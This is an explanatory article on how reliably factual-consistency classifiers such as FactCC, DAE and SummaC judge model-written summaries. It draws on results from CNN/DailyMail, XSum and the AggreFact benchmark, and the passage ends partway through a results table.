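# How reliable factual-consistency classifiers are as evaluators of model outputs

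## What a factual-consistency classifier does and how it is tested

A factual-consistency classifier is a trained model that scores how well a source text supports an output that another model wrote from it. The source may be a news article and the output its summary, or the source may be a contract and the output an answer to a question about it. Developers use these scores to rank language models, filter training data and reward a model during training. All of these uses assume that the score drops when an output contains the kind of error that models actually make.

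### Consistency and truth

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) illustrates the types of error it lists with a short passage about vaccines. Suppose three models summarise this simplified version: "The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014."

- "The first Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019."
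- "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014."
- "The first Ebola vaccine, which the FDA approved in 2019, came from Merck."

The source supports the summary about US approval and contradicts the one that gives 2014 as the year. The summary that mentions Merck is correct that Merck made the vaccine, but the source doesn't contain that information.

An output is factually consistent if the given source supports every statement in it, whether or not the source is itself true. Factuality is agreement with the world. The Merck summary is factual but not consistent. If the source had the wrong year, a summary that repeated it would be consistent but false. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) likewise distinguishes its task from fact checking, which compares a claim with all available knowledge. Usage varies across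 the field, however. Pagnoni and colleagues use "factuality" for agreement with the article, and *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools eleven human-labelled datasets, treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms.

Consistency errors come in two kinds. An intrinsic error misstates what the source says, as the 2014 summary does, and an extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain, as the Merck summary does. The terms come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples of an extrinsic error, a summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but the article never gave the year. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, use "intrinsic" only for contradictions, whereas Maynez and colleagues also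 apply it to a summary that combines words from the article into a claim the article does not confirm. Pagnoni and colleagues divide errors further, with separate categories for a wrong verb ("rejected" for "approved"), a wrong entity, a wrong date or place, a pronoun that refers to nothing, and events in the wrong order.

Researchers disagree about whether the Merck summary should be marked down. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary. *TRUE* rejects them because deciding what is true of the world depends on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs, while deciding what a source supports requires only the two texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) is equally strict, and cites the finding that summarisers were mostly wrong when they went beyond the source. That finding reflects the systems of its time. In the study by Maynez and colleagues,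 over 90% of the unsupported content from even the best system was false. But that system, the only one of the four pretrained on large amounts of text, also had the highest share of summaries that were unsupported but true, at 7.8%, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the others. As models learn more from pretraining, a strict classifier will more often flag additions that readers would welcome.

### From a score to a verdict

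A score usually lies between 0 and 1. Outputs that score above a chosen threshold count as consistent, and the rest count as inconsistent. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more consistent outputs. Some researchers set the threshold at 0.5. Others choose the value that works best on a set of labelled examples, and Laban and colleagues choose a separate one for each dataset.

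Many classifiers borrow their scores from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another. An NLI model returns a probability for each of the three answers, and the probability of entailment can serve as a consistency score. Early attempts failed. Kryściński and colleagues found that a standard NLI model did hardly better than chance on summaries. Laban and colleagues traced much of the trouble to length, because NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences and the researchers had been giving them whole articles. In one of their examples, the model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91 although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. They then ran the model on every pair of an article sentence and a summary sentence, with these results:

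| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The unsupported sentence is now easy to identify, but judging the whole summary still requires a single score. The simpler of the two methods in *SummaC* averages the bottom row, which gives 0.67, so the flawed summary passes at a threshold of 0.5. Using the lowest value instead gives 0.04, and the summary fails. One unsupported sentence also lowers the average less in a longer output. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the mean is 0.89.

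Only the lowest value matches the definition, under which one unsupported statement makes the whole output inconsistent. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests answers to questions about long documents, follows this rule and fails a response for a single ungrounded claim. Fractions are still common. *HalluScan* (2026) scores a response by the share of its claims that have support, and *Faithful by Design* (2026), an evaluation of clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports the share of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5. A fraction gives more information about a long text, but a score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the unsupported statement is a harmless embellishment or a wrong dose.

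People who label whole summaries may also average over the sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models rate summaries sentence by sentence on four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, human verdicts on whole summaries correlated better with the mean of the sentence ratings than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. A classifier that still gives a high score to a summary with one bad sentence can therefore agree better with the human labels than one that follows the definition.

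Other metrics use question answering. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a metric that generates questions from the summary, has a model answer each one twice, once from the summary and once from the article, and averages the overlap between the answers. In the paper's example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. Asked "Who scored their first try of the season?", the model answers Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the article. The mismatch lowers the score and shows a human reader where the error is.

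An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to assess an output, without training it for that task. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* relies on such judges. They are flexible but do not always beat older components. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) introduced more and more errors into correct answers and measured how steadily each method's score fell. The judges generally did worse than a pipeline in which a language model splits the answer into sentences and an NLI model checks them. Scores from one judge, built on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the amount of error introduced, where −1 would be perfect. A pipeline with the 12-billion-parameter version reached −0.96. Some of that difference may come from model size, and both models are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

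### Two news datasets and a shortage of labels

Most early tests used summaries of news articles from two collections. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, was originally built for a question-answering task. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) turned it into a summarisation dataset by joining each story's bullet-point highlights into a summary. It has 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53 words over three or four sentences. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a rival dataset, found that these summaries have a strong bias toward extraction, or copying passages from the article.

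Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They collected 226,711 BBC articles, removed the introductory sentence from each and used it as the summary. About 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 54% for both CNN and DailyMail. XSum summaries are therefore highly abstractive, meaning that they reword and condense instead of copying. They also often contain facts, such as a person's first name, that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the human-written XSum summaries they examined, so a model trained on these examples learns to add unsupported content.

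Model summaries for CNN/DailyMail and XSum differ accordingly. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one error in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries, all written by systems from before 2021. The most frequent errors on CNN/DailyMail were wrong entities and unclear references, while on XSum the most frequent was content that was not in the article. A classifier that does well on one dataset has therefore been tested on only some of the errors found in the other. Wang and colleagues' metric correlated with human judgments at 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.17 on XSum.

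Training a classifier directly on real errors would require many human-labelled outputs. Labelling is slow, because annotators have to read the entire article to be sure that something is absent from it, and it is hard to do reliably. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people give the same label, corrected for chance agreement; 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Wang and colleagues obtained 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues reached 0.58 after giving annotators tutorials and an entrance test. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing, judged the labels too poor to use, and annotated 1,434 examples themselves, which is enough to test a classifier but far too few to train one of the usual kind from scratch.

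Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, the first widely used classifier of its type, on synthetic perturbations. A synthetic perturbation is a deliberate change to a correct text, such as a swapped name or an inserted "not", that introduces an error. Whoever makes the change knows the label in advance, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Huang and colleagues objected in their survey that rules can hardly imitate every type of error, and that the texts being edited, which are article sentences and human-written summaries, differ from what summarisation models write. They concluded that classifiers trained this way had very limited effect on real outputs.

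### Counting the mistakes

To test a classifier, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. If an inconsistent output is the thing to be detected, there are four possible results: a true positive (TP) is an inconsistent output that the classifier flags, a false negative (FN) is one that it passes, a true negative (TN) is a consistent output that it passes, and a false positive (FP) is a consistent output that it flags. A false negative is also called a missed error. The usual measures follow from these counts:

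- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Sensitivity is the share of inconsistent outputs the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of consistent outputs it passes. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged outputs that are inconsistent.

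Imagine 100 outputs, 14 of them flawed. One classifier passes everything. Another flags 27 outputs, 10 of them correctly.

| | Passes everything | Flags 27 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged (TP) | 0 | 10 |
| Flawed but passed (FN) | 14 | 4 |
| Sound and passed (TN) | 86 | 69 |
| Sound but flagged (FP) | 0 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 71% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% |
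| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76% |
| F1 | 0% | 49% |

When errors are rare, a classifier that never finds one can have the highest accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for any classifier that always gives the same answer, however rare the errors are. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of fact-checking research, list accuracy and F1 among the most widely used measures and warn that they can mislead when one label dominates. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries in the six datasets they combined ranges from under 7% to over 90%.

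F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. Laban and colleagues treat "consistent" as positive. Under that convention, the classifier that passes everything has an F1 of 92% instead of zero, while its balanced accuracy stays at 50%. Its macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels, is 46%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used macro F1 to select the LLM judges for its updated grounding test.

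Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it does not depend on how common errors are. The more useful classifier in the table correctly flags 10 flawed outputs but wrongly flags 17 sound ones. If only 2 outputs in 100 were flawed, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag one or two and wrongly flag about 19, and its balanced accuracy would still be 76%.

All these figures require a threshold, unlike the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *TRUE* recommends AUC for comparing methods whose scores lie on different scales. But anyone who filters outputs has to set a threshold, usually using data that differs from the outputs they will filter. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) imitated this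 by fitting each method's threshold on some of the *TRUE* datasets and measuring accuracy on another. The ranking of the methods changed, and a question-answering metric overtook the NLI model that had led by AUC. In one of the worst cases, on the SummEval dataset, BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are, had an AUC of 0.67 but an accuracy of 18.4%. A classifier that rejected every summary would have the same accuracy, since 81.6% of the summaries in that dataset are consistent.

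## FactCC: a classifier trained on errors made by rule

Kryściński and colleagues designed FactCC after studying the mistakes of the summarisation models of the time. Most mistakes involved a wrong name, number or pronoun, while negation and common-sense errors were rarer. The models also stayed close to the article, mostly rewording single sentences. The researchers wrote a program that imitates such mistakes by editing sentences from articles, and used it to make about a million labelled examples.

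FactCC checks each summary sentence against the whole article. Checking it against single article sentences is often not enough, because a summary sentence may combine facts from several places, and an article sentence may use "he" for someone named two paragraphs earlier.

### How the program makes an example

The program picks a random sentence from a news article and then goes through these steps:

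1. It keeps the sentence unchanged as a consistent example.
2. It makes further consistent examples by back-translation, which means translating the sentence into another language and back into English. The researchers used Google's translation service with French, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.
3. It makes inconsistent examples from the original and the paraphrases. One rule replaces a name with another name from the article, and a similar rule does this for numbers and dates. A pronoun rule swaps, for example, "his" for "your". A negation rule adds "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or removes it.
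4. It adds noise by randomly repeating or deleting words, which leaves the label as it was. Summarisation models make such slips too, and the classifier should ignore them.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate the rules with a sentence about Apple. In this adapted version, each change applies to the full original sentence:

| Step | Result | Label |
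|---|---|---|
| Original | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | Consistent |
| Paraphrase | Customers have accused Apple of misinformation over its new iPad 3.0 version. | Consistent |
| Name swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new *iPhone* 3.0 version. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad *10* version. | Inconsistent |
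| Pronoun swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over *her* new iPad 3.0 version. | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Apple has *not* been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | Inconsistent |
| Noise | Apple has *has* been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | Unchanged |

The labels depend on assumptions that are sometimes wrong. In one example, a paraphrase is labeled consistent even though it adds that customers were the ones who accused Apple, a detail missing from the original sentence.

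Some of the edits are easy to spot without reading the article. The name rule treats people, places and organisations as one group, so in an example from Kryściński and colleagues "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A classifier could learn to reject such a sentence because it reads oddly. The consistent examples are each a copy or paraphrase of a single article sentence, so the classifier is never trained on a correct sentence that combines facts from several.

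The program produced 1,003,355 examples from CNN/DailyMail articles, 50.2% of them inconsistent. The researchers used these to train the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Training took about 23 hours on eight graphics processors. They saved the model at several points during training and kept the version that did best on 931 human-labelled sentences from real summaries, so the method still needed some human labels. They also trained a variant, FactCCX, which highlights the suspect words in the summary and the relevant passage in the article.

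### Results on real summaries

For comparison, the researchers trained the same BERT model on two human-labelled datasets, MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They tested all the models on 503 summary sentences from CNN/DailyMail that they had labelled themselves and on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail: balanced accuracy | CNN/DailyMail: F1 | XSum: balanced accuracy | XSum: F1 |
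|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.39% | 0.86 | 59.92% | 0.58 |
| FEVER | 52.07% | 0.88 | 55.23% | 0.26 |
| Rule-made errors (FactCC) | 72.65% | 0.86 | 54.11% | 0.73 |

On CNN/DailyMail, FactCC was more than 20 points ahead of the NLI model in balanced accuracy, but the two had the same F1. The reason is that errors are rare in this test set. It contains 441 consistent and 62 inconsistent sentences, according to Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*. The F1 in the table also appears to be a micro-average, which pools the results for both labels before applying the formula. With two labels, every mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for the other, and the micro-average equals plain accuracy. The following counts reproduce the published scores:

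| | NLI model | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent sentences flagged, out of 62 | 3 | 34 |
| Consistent sentences flagged, out of 441 | 9 | 42 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 503 | 435 | 433 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 51% | 73% |

FactCC found 31 more errors than the NLI model but raised 33 more false alarms, so the two gave almost the same number of correct verdicts. A classifier that passed every sentence would have an accuracy of 88%, and the highest F1 in the column, the FEVER model's, is also 88%.

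The difference is visible in the paper's 2019 preprint, where Kryściński and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.09 for the NLI model and 0.51 for FactCC. These figures fit an F1 that treats "inconsistent" as the positive label. The balanced accuracies differ slightly between the preprint and the later version. Kryściński and colleagues note on their code page that they corrected some examples paired with the wrong article and recomputed the scores.

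FactCC therefore missed 28 of the 62 errors, or 45%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 42% to 67%. Differences of a few points between classifiers on this test set could easily be due to chance.

On XSum the order reversed. The NLI model did best, but its score of 59.92% is only about 10 points above chance. Kryściński and colleagues had expected the reversal because people wrote the MNLI and FEVER claims in their own words, while FactCC's rules never produce a paraphrase of several sentences at once.

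About 10% of the labelled XSum summaries are consistent. If the F1 column is again a micro-average, FactCC flagged about 78% of the inconsistent summaries but also about 70% of the consistent ones. The NLI model flagged roughly 58% of the inconsistent summaries and 38% of the consistent ones. FactCC seems to have rejected most summaries whose wording departed from the article, whether or not they contained an error.

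### What FactCC gets wrong

Kryściński and colleagues read the examples that FactCC had misjudged. Most involved common-sense mistakes, which people notice at once but are hard to produce by rule. FactCC also did badly on highly abstractive sentences, especially when the evidence for them was spread across the article. The rules also do not adequately cover events in the wrong order, or pronouns and descriptions that refer to the wrong person.

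The paper includes a dozen of FactCC's verdicts, and the errors it missed are unlike the ones made by rule. In one example, North Korea accused Mexico of illegally holding a cargo ship, but the summary says it accused Mexico of "using" the ship. None of the rules changes a main verb in this way. In another, the article says that police had not released further details about a dead motorcyclist, but the summary says that the motorcyclist "has been named".

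FactCC did catch a summary in which the film-maker Joss Whedon accuses himself of stealing an idea. The summariser had put his name where the name of the novelist suing him belonged, an error that closely resembles a name swap.

In the published examples of false alarms, FactCC rejected correct rewordings of the source. It rejected a summary that called the charges against a man baseless, although his lawyer had called the allegations "completely unsubstantiated". It also rejected a correct statement that the television series *The Dukes of Hazzard* ran from 1979 to 1985, which combined dates from two sentences in the source.

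The researchers also tested whether the highlights from FactCCX help people check summaries. Annotators who saw them worked 21% faster, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Both values are low, and agreement could rise because everyone looks at the same highlighted words, even if the highlights are wrong. When annotators marked the relevant passages without seeing the model's highlights, the model's highlight in the article fell entirely within theirs 65% of the time.

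### Checking links between words

A single label for a sentence does not identify which part is wrong. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, proposed a classifier called dependency arc entailment (DAE), which judges each dependency arc in a sentence. An arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject or a noun and its adjective. In an example from their 2021 paper, a summary implies that games were arrested. The article does not support the arc between "arrested" and "games", but it does support the arc between "seven" and "games", because it mentions seven games.

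DAE works in three steps:

1. A parser finds the arcs in the output.
2. A language model reads the source and the output together and represents each word as a list of numbers. The first version used ELECTRA, which is about the same size as FactCC's BERT model.
3. For each arc, a final layer takes the numbers for the two words and returns the probability that the source supports the relationship between them.

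The 2020 version then averages the arc probabilities to score the sentence. Goyal and Durrett chose the average because the lowest probability gave very unstable results. The 2021 version labels the whole summary inconsistent if it judges even one arc unsupported.

DAE was trained without human labels, using errors from a real language model. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of a sentence, which were ranked by the probability the model gave them. The lowest-ranked versions were assumed to contain mistakes. Arcs that also occurred in the original sentence or in a reference paraphrase counted as supported. New arcs in the three lowest-ranked versions counted as unsupported, except that any also found in the top-ranked version were left unlabelled. On 100 sentence pairs, these automatic labels agreed with the researchers' hand labels 82% of the time.

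They also trained a version on artificial errors made by swapping words of the same part of speech. It classified 98.5% of arcs correctly on new examples with swapped words, but only 71.6% on the output of the paraphrasing model and 29.6% on sentences in which a synonym had replaced a word. Every arc in the synonym examples was labelled "supported", so this version wrongly rejected about 70% of them, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar word as an error. The version trained on the paraphrasing model's mistakes scored 90.2%, 88.4% and 82.9% on the same three tests.

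DAE has weaknesses too. Its arcs do not mark negation or words such as "all" and "some", so the model has to infer these from context. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) compared DAE and two other metrics with human labels from Pagnoni and colleagues for 2,250 summaries. DAE was the best of the three on errors whose content a reader cannot verify from the article, but it did poorly on errors within a single event, such as a wrong participant, and on errors in how sentences connect.

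### Artificial and real errors compared

FactCC's training method assumes that a classifier which detects rule-made errors will also detect a summariser's own errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested this assumption, first by comparing the errors themselves. They used 100 XSum summaries by BART, at the time a leading summarisation model, and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten systems. They sorted each error by whether it concerned a name or number, an event, or another noun phrase, and by whether it was intrinsic or extrinsic. They did the same for artificial errors made with FactCC's rules and for errors in low-ranked paraphrases.

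On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. The other 40% were intrinsic, and many came from incorrectly combining distant parts of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries from FactCC's validation set had any error, and most of these errors misdescribed an event. They typically arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary placed two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there.

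FactCC's rules produce few errors like these. They produce some intrinsic errors about events, but almost all of those come from swapped pronouns. The name rule takes its replacement from the article, so it cannot add a name that the article lacks. *CLIFF* (2021), which used corrupted summaries to train summarisers, notes the same limitation of name swaps. To get extrinsic errors, it removed a phrase from a correct summary and had a language model fill the gap. In one case, an owl found in Flintshire became one found "in a field in South Yorkshire".

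The mismatch looks even larger when only names and numbers are counted. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries by BART. The source articles did not support 862 of them, although 441 of these were true. Only 55 misrepresented something in the article, the kind of mistake that FactCC's name and number rules imitate.

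Goyal and Durrett's percentages come from small samples and depend on judgment. The two researchers agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong in the 50 summaries they both labelled. The difference between the two datasets is still clear, so rules written for one would not suit the other.

### High scores on artificial errors only

Goyal and Durrett next measured what this mismatch does to a classifier. They made training data in two ways, with FactCC's rules and with the tenth-ranked output of a paraphrasing model, and they did so separately for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On each set they trained three kinds of classifier:

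- A whole-summary classifier works like FactCC and gives a single verdict.
- DAE learns from a label for each arc.
- DAE-Weak also judges arcs, but learns only from labels for whole summaries.

DAE-Weak has to infer which arcs are wrong. Every arc in a consistent summary must have support, while an inconsistent summary must have at least one unsupported arc, which must be new, meaning that it does not occur in the article. Suppose an inconsistent summary has three new arcs with probabilities of support *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The probability that at least one of them lacks support is 1 − *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃. With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, this is 1 − 0.144, or about 0.86. Training raises this probability for inconsistent summaries and raises the arcs' probabilities of support for consistent ones.

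The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. "Artificial" means new examples made in the same way as the training data, and "real" means human-labelled summaries.

| Classifier and training data | CNN/DailyMail: artificial | CNN/DailyMail: real | XSum: artificial | XSum: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-summary, rules | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Whole-summary, paraphrases | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
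| DAE, rules | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| DAE, paraphrases | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| DAE-Weak, rules | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| DAE-Weak, paraphrases | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

All the classifiers scored above 90% on artificial errors. When trained on rule-made data, they reached about 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, but none did much better than chance on XSum. The original FactCC was trained only on CNN/DailyMail, so its poor XSum result might have been due to unfamiliar articles. These classifiers were trained on XSum material and still failed. They had learned to recognise the artificial errors, but this did not carry over to the summariser's own mistakes.

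Although a paraphrasing model's errors come from a language model, training classifiers on them worked no better on real summaries than training on errors made by rule. On CNN/DailyMail, it worked worse for every kind of classifier. A paraphrasing model rewords one sentence, whereas an XSum summariser condenses a whole article into a sentence, so the two probably make different kinds of errors. Later researchers gave language models the source document and had them write errors based on it.

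Accuracy on artificial errors did not even help in choosing between versions of the same classifier. During training, that accuracy stayed high or rose steadily, while accuracy on real CNN/DailyMail summaries went up and down. The 2020 paper had found something similar for NLI training. As an ELECTRA model improved steadily on MNLI, its ability to rank a correct summary sentence above an incorrect one varied widely.

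### Training on human labels

Human-labelled examples were much more effective than artificial ones, even in small numbers. Goyal and Durrett divided the 2,500 XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues into 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. The labels mark the exact words that the article does not support, so Goyal and Durrett could derive a label for each arc. Trained on these arc labels, DAE reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on XSum. With only one label per summary, DAE-Weak reached 70.9% and the whole-summary classifier 65.6%. The same three classifiers had scored between 50.9% and 54.2% after training on 40,000 or more artificial examples.

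Part of the gain may come from shared labelling conventions. The training and test labels came from the same annotation project, so they reflected the same conventions about what counts as unsupported, which no artificial dataset could match.

The improvement did not carry over to CNN/DailyMail, where the best classifier trained on XSum labels reached only 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for DAE trained on errors made by rule. Goyal and Durrett attribute this to the different kinds of error in the two datasets. A classifier trained mostly on invented details has few examples of sentences that use only words from the article but connect them wrongly. The different error rates may also have contributed. About 90% of the labelled XSum summaries are inconsistent, compared with 12% of the CNN/DailyMail test sentences, so a classifier trained on XSum may flag too many sentences as inconsistent.

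Labels did transfer between summarisation systems within XSum. Goyal and Durrett trained DAE on summaries from other sources, with or without 200 additional examples from the system under test:

| System under test | With its own summaries | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 79.6 | 82.3 |
| PTGEN | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| TConvS2S | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| TRANS2S | 84.5 | 85.3 |

The additional examples helped with only one of the four systems. All four had learned to summarise from the same XSum articles, so the result suggests only that a developer can reuse labels for similar systems trained on the same data. The four systems also predate the large language models that developers now evaluate. Goyal and Durrett later used the DAE classifier to mask unsupported words in a summariser's training data.

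### The same gap in error correction

Cao and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2020, when they tried to repair summaries as well as judge them. They introduced wrong names, numbers, dates and pronouns into 30% of the human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries and trained BART to restore the original text. The corrector also works as a classifier, because any summary it changes counts as inconsistent.

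| | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries tested | 5,780 | 62 |
| Share that the corrector changed | 95% | 31% |
| Share that it repaired | 62% | 18% |

The real errors come from the same test set that Kryściński and colleagues used for FactCC. The table probably understates the gap in repairs between artificial and real errors, because an artificial error counted as repaired only if the corrected summary matched the original word for word, while for real errors the researchers read the result and accepted any consistent version.

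One failed repair shows how the training data shaped the corrector. An article reported that an attack had killed 147 people, including 142 students, and left 19 in critical condition. The summary read "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". The corrector replaced 147 with 19, so the summary now counted 142 students among 19 people. It had learned to swap one number for another, but fixing this sentence also required removing "including 142 students".

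More recent studies report the same kind of gap in other tasks. *World Models in Words* (2026) trained a vision-language model to prefer physically valid descriptions of how a scene changes. The model chose correctly 79% of the time on new types of artificial error and 71% of the time on errors it had made before this training. This 8-point drop is much smaller than the one on XSum.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) asked large language models to find wrong words in text written by people. The models did substantially worse on 147 errors from published corrections than on artificial word replacements. The paper suggests that the real errors require more background knowledge and follow more complex patterns. Since replaced words can be easier even for a general model to find, training on artificial errors is not the only source of the gap in performance.

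### Where rule-made errors helped

Kryściński and colleagues argue that, for summaries that stay close to the source, artificial errors in the right kind of text are better training data than human labels from a related task. Their CNN/DailyMail results support this, with FactCC scoring 72.65% and the NLI model 51.39%. In a test that asks a model to score a correct summary sentence above an incorrect one, FactCC chose wrongly in 30.0% of pairs, slightly less often than the BERT model trained on MNLI (32.1%). Goyal and Durrett's results also support this, because on CNN/DailyMail the rules produced better classifiers than either the low-ranked paraphrases or the human labels from XSum.

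However, the NLI models in this comparison were weak baselines. They were trained on short passages but tested on whole articles. The researchers had also removed every "neutral" pair from MNLI before training, so these models had no examples of claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

In Goyal and Durrett's 2020 study, an ELECTRA model trained on MNLI chose the correct sentence in 82.0% of pairs in the same ranking test, compared with 70.0% for FactCC. DAE scored 83.6% and people scored 83.9%. ELECTRA is a better starting model than FactCC's BERT, so the training data explain only part of the difference.

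The clearest evidence against the defence comes from FactCC's own test set, where Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 75.9% for FactCC and 89.5% for a method that applies an NLI model sentence by sentence. On the other five datasets in their collection, FactCC scored between 57.6% and 63.1%. The second method's NLI model had already been trained on human-labelled sentence pairs, and the researchers used 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples only to set the 50 weights that combine the sentence scores.

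## AggreFact: the same metrics on older and newer summarisation systems

By 2022 researchers were using thousands of hand-labelled summaries to compare FactCC with newer metrics. Most of these summaries came from outdated systems, and some contained crude mistakes such as repetition. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, suspected that the newer metrics had mostly become better at finding the mistakes of these older systems, and built the AggreFact benchmark to test this.

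### Nine datasets, split by the age of the system

AggreFact pools nine human-labelled datasets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. Five come from Laban and colleagues' benchmark. Tang and colleagues left out that benchmark's sixth dataset because its original task was to rank pairs of summaries. They added four other datasets, mostly with summaries by more recent systems. While removing duplicates, they found 100 summaries with conflicting labels in different datasets and resolved the conflicts by hand.

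They divided the summaries by the type of system that wrote them:

| Group | Examples | CNN/DailyMail test summaries | XSum test summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Transformer | Pointer-generator network, Bottom-Up | 2,166 | 430 |
| Early Transformer | BERTSum, GPT-2 | 375 | 423 |
| Newest | BART, PEGASUS, T5 | 559 | 558 |

BART, PEGASUS and T5 are Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Developers pretrained them on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) to write summaries.

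Tang and colleagues tested DAE and eight other metrics. Two are the sentence-by-sentence methods of Laban and colleagues: SummaC-ZS, which averages the sentence scores, and SummaC-Conv, which learns how to combine them. QuestEval and QAFactEval use question answering. The other four are prompts that ask the early 2023 version of ChatGPT for a yes or no, a yes or no after step-by-step reasoning, a score from 0 to 100, or one to five stars. For metrics that needed a threshold, Tang and colleagues used labelled validation summaries to choose a separate one for each dataset and age group.

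### A decline on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. DAE has no scores for the older XSum systems because it was trained on human labels for those systems' summaries.

| Metric | CNN/DM: pre-Transformer | CNN/DM: early Transformer | CNN/DM: newest | XSum: pre-Transformer | XSum: early Transformer | XSum: newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
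| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
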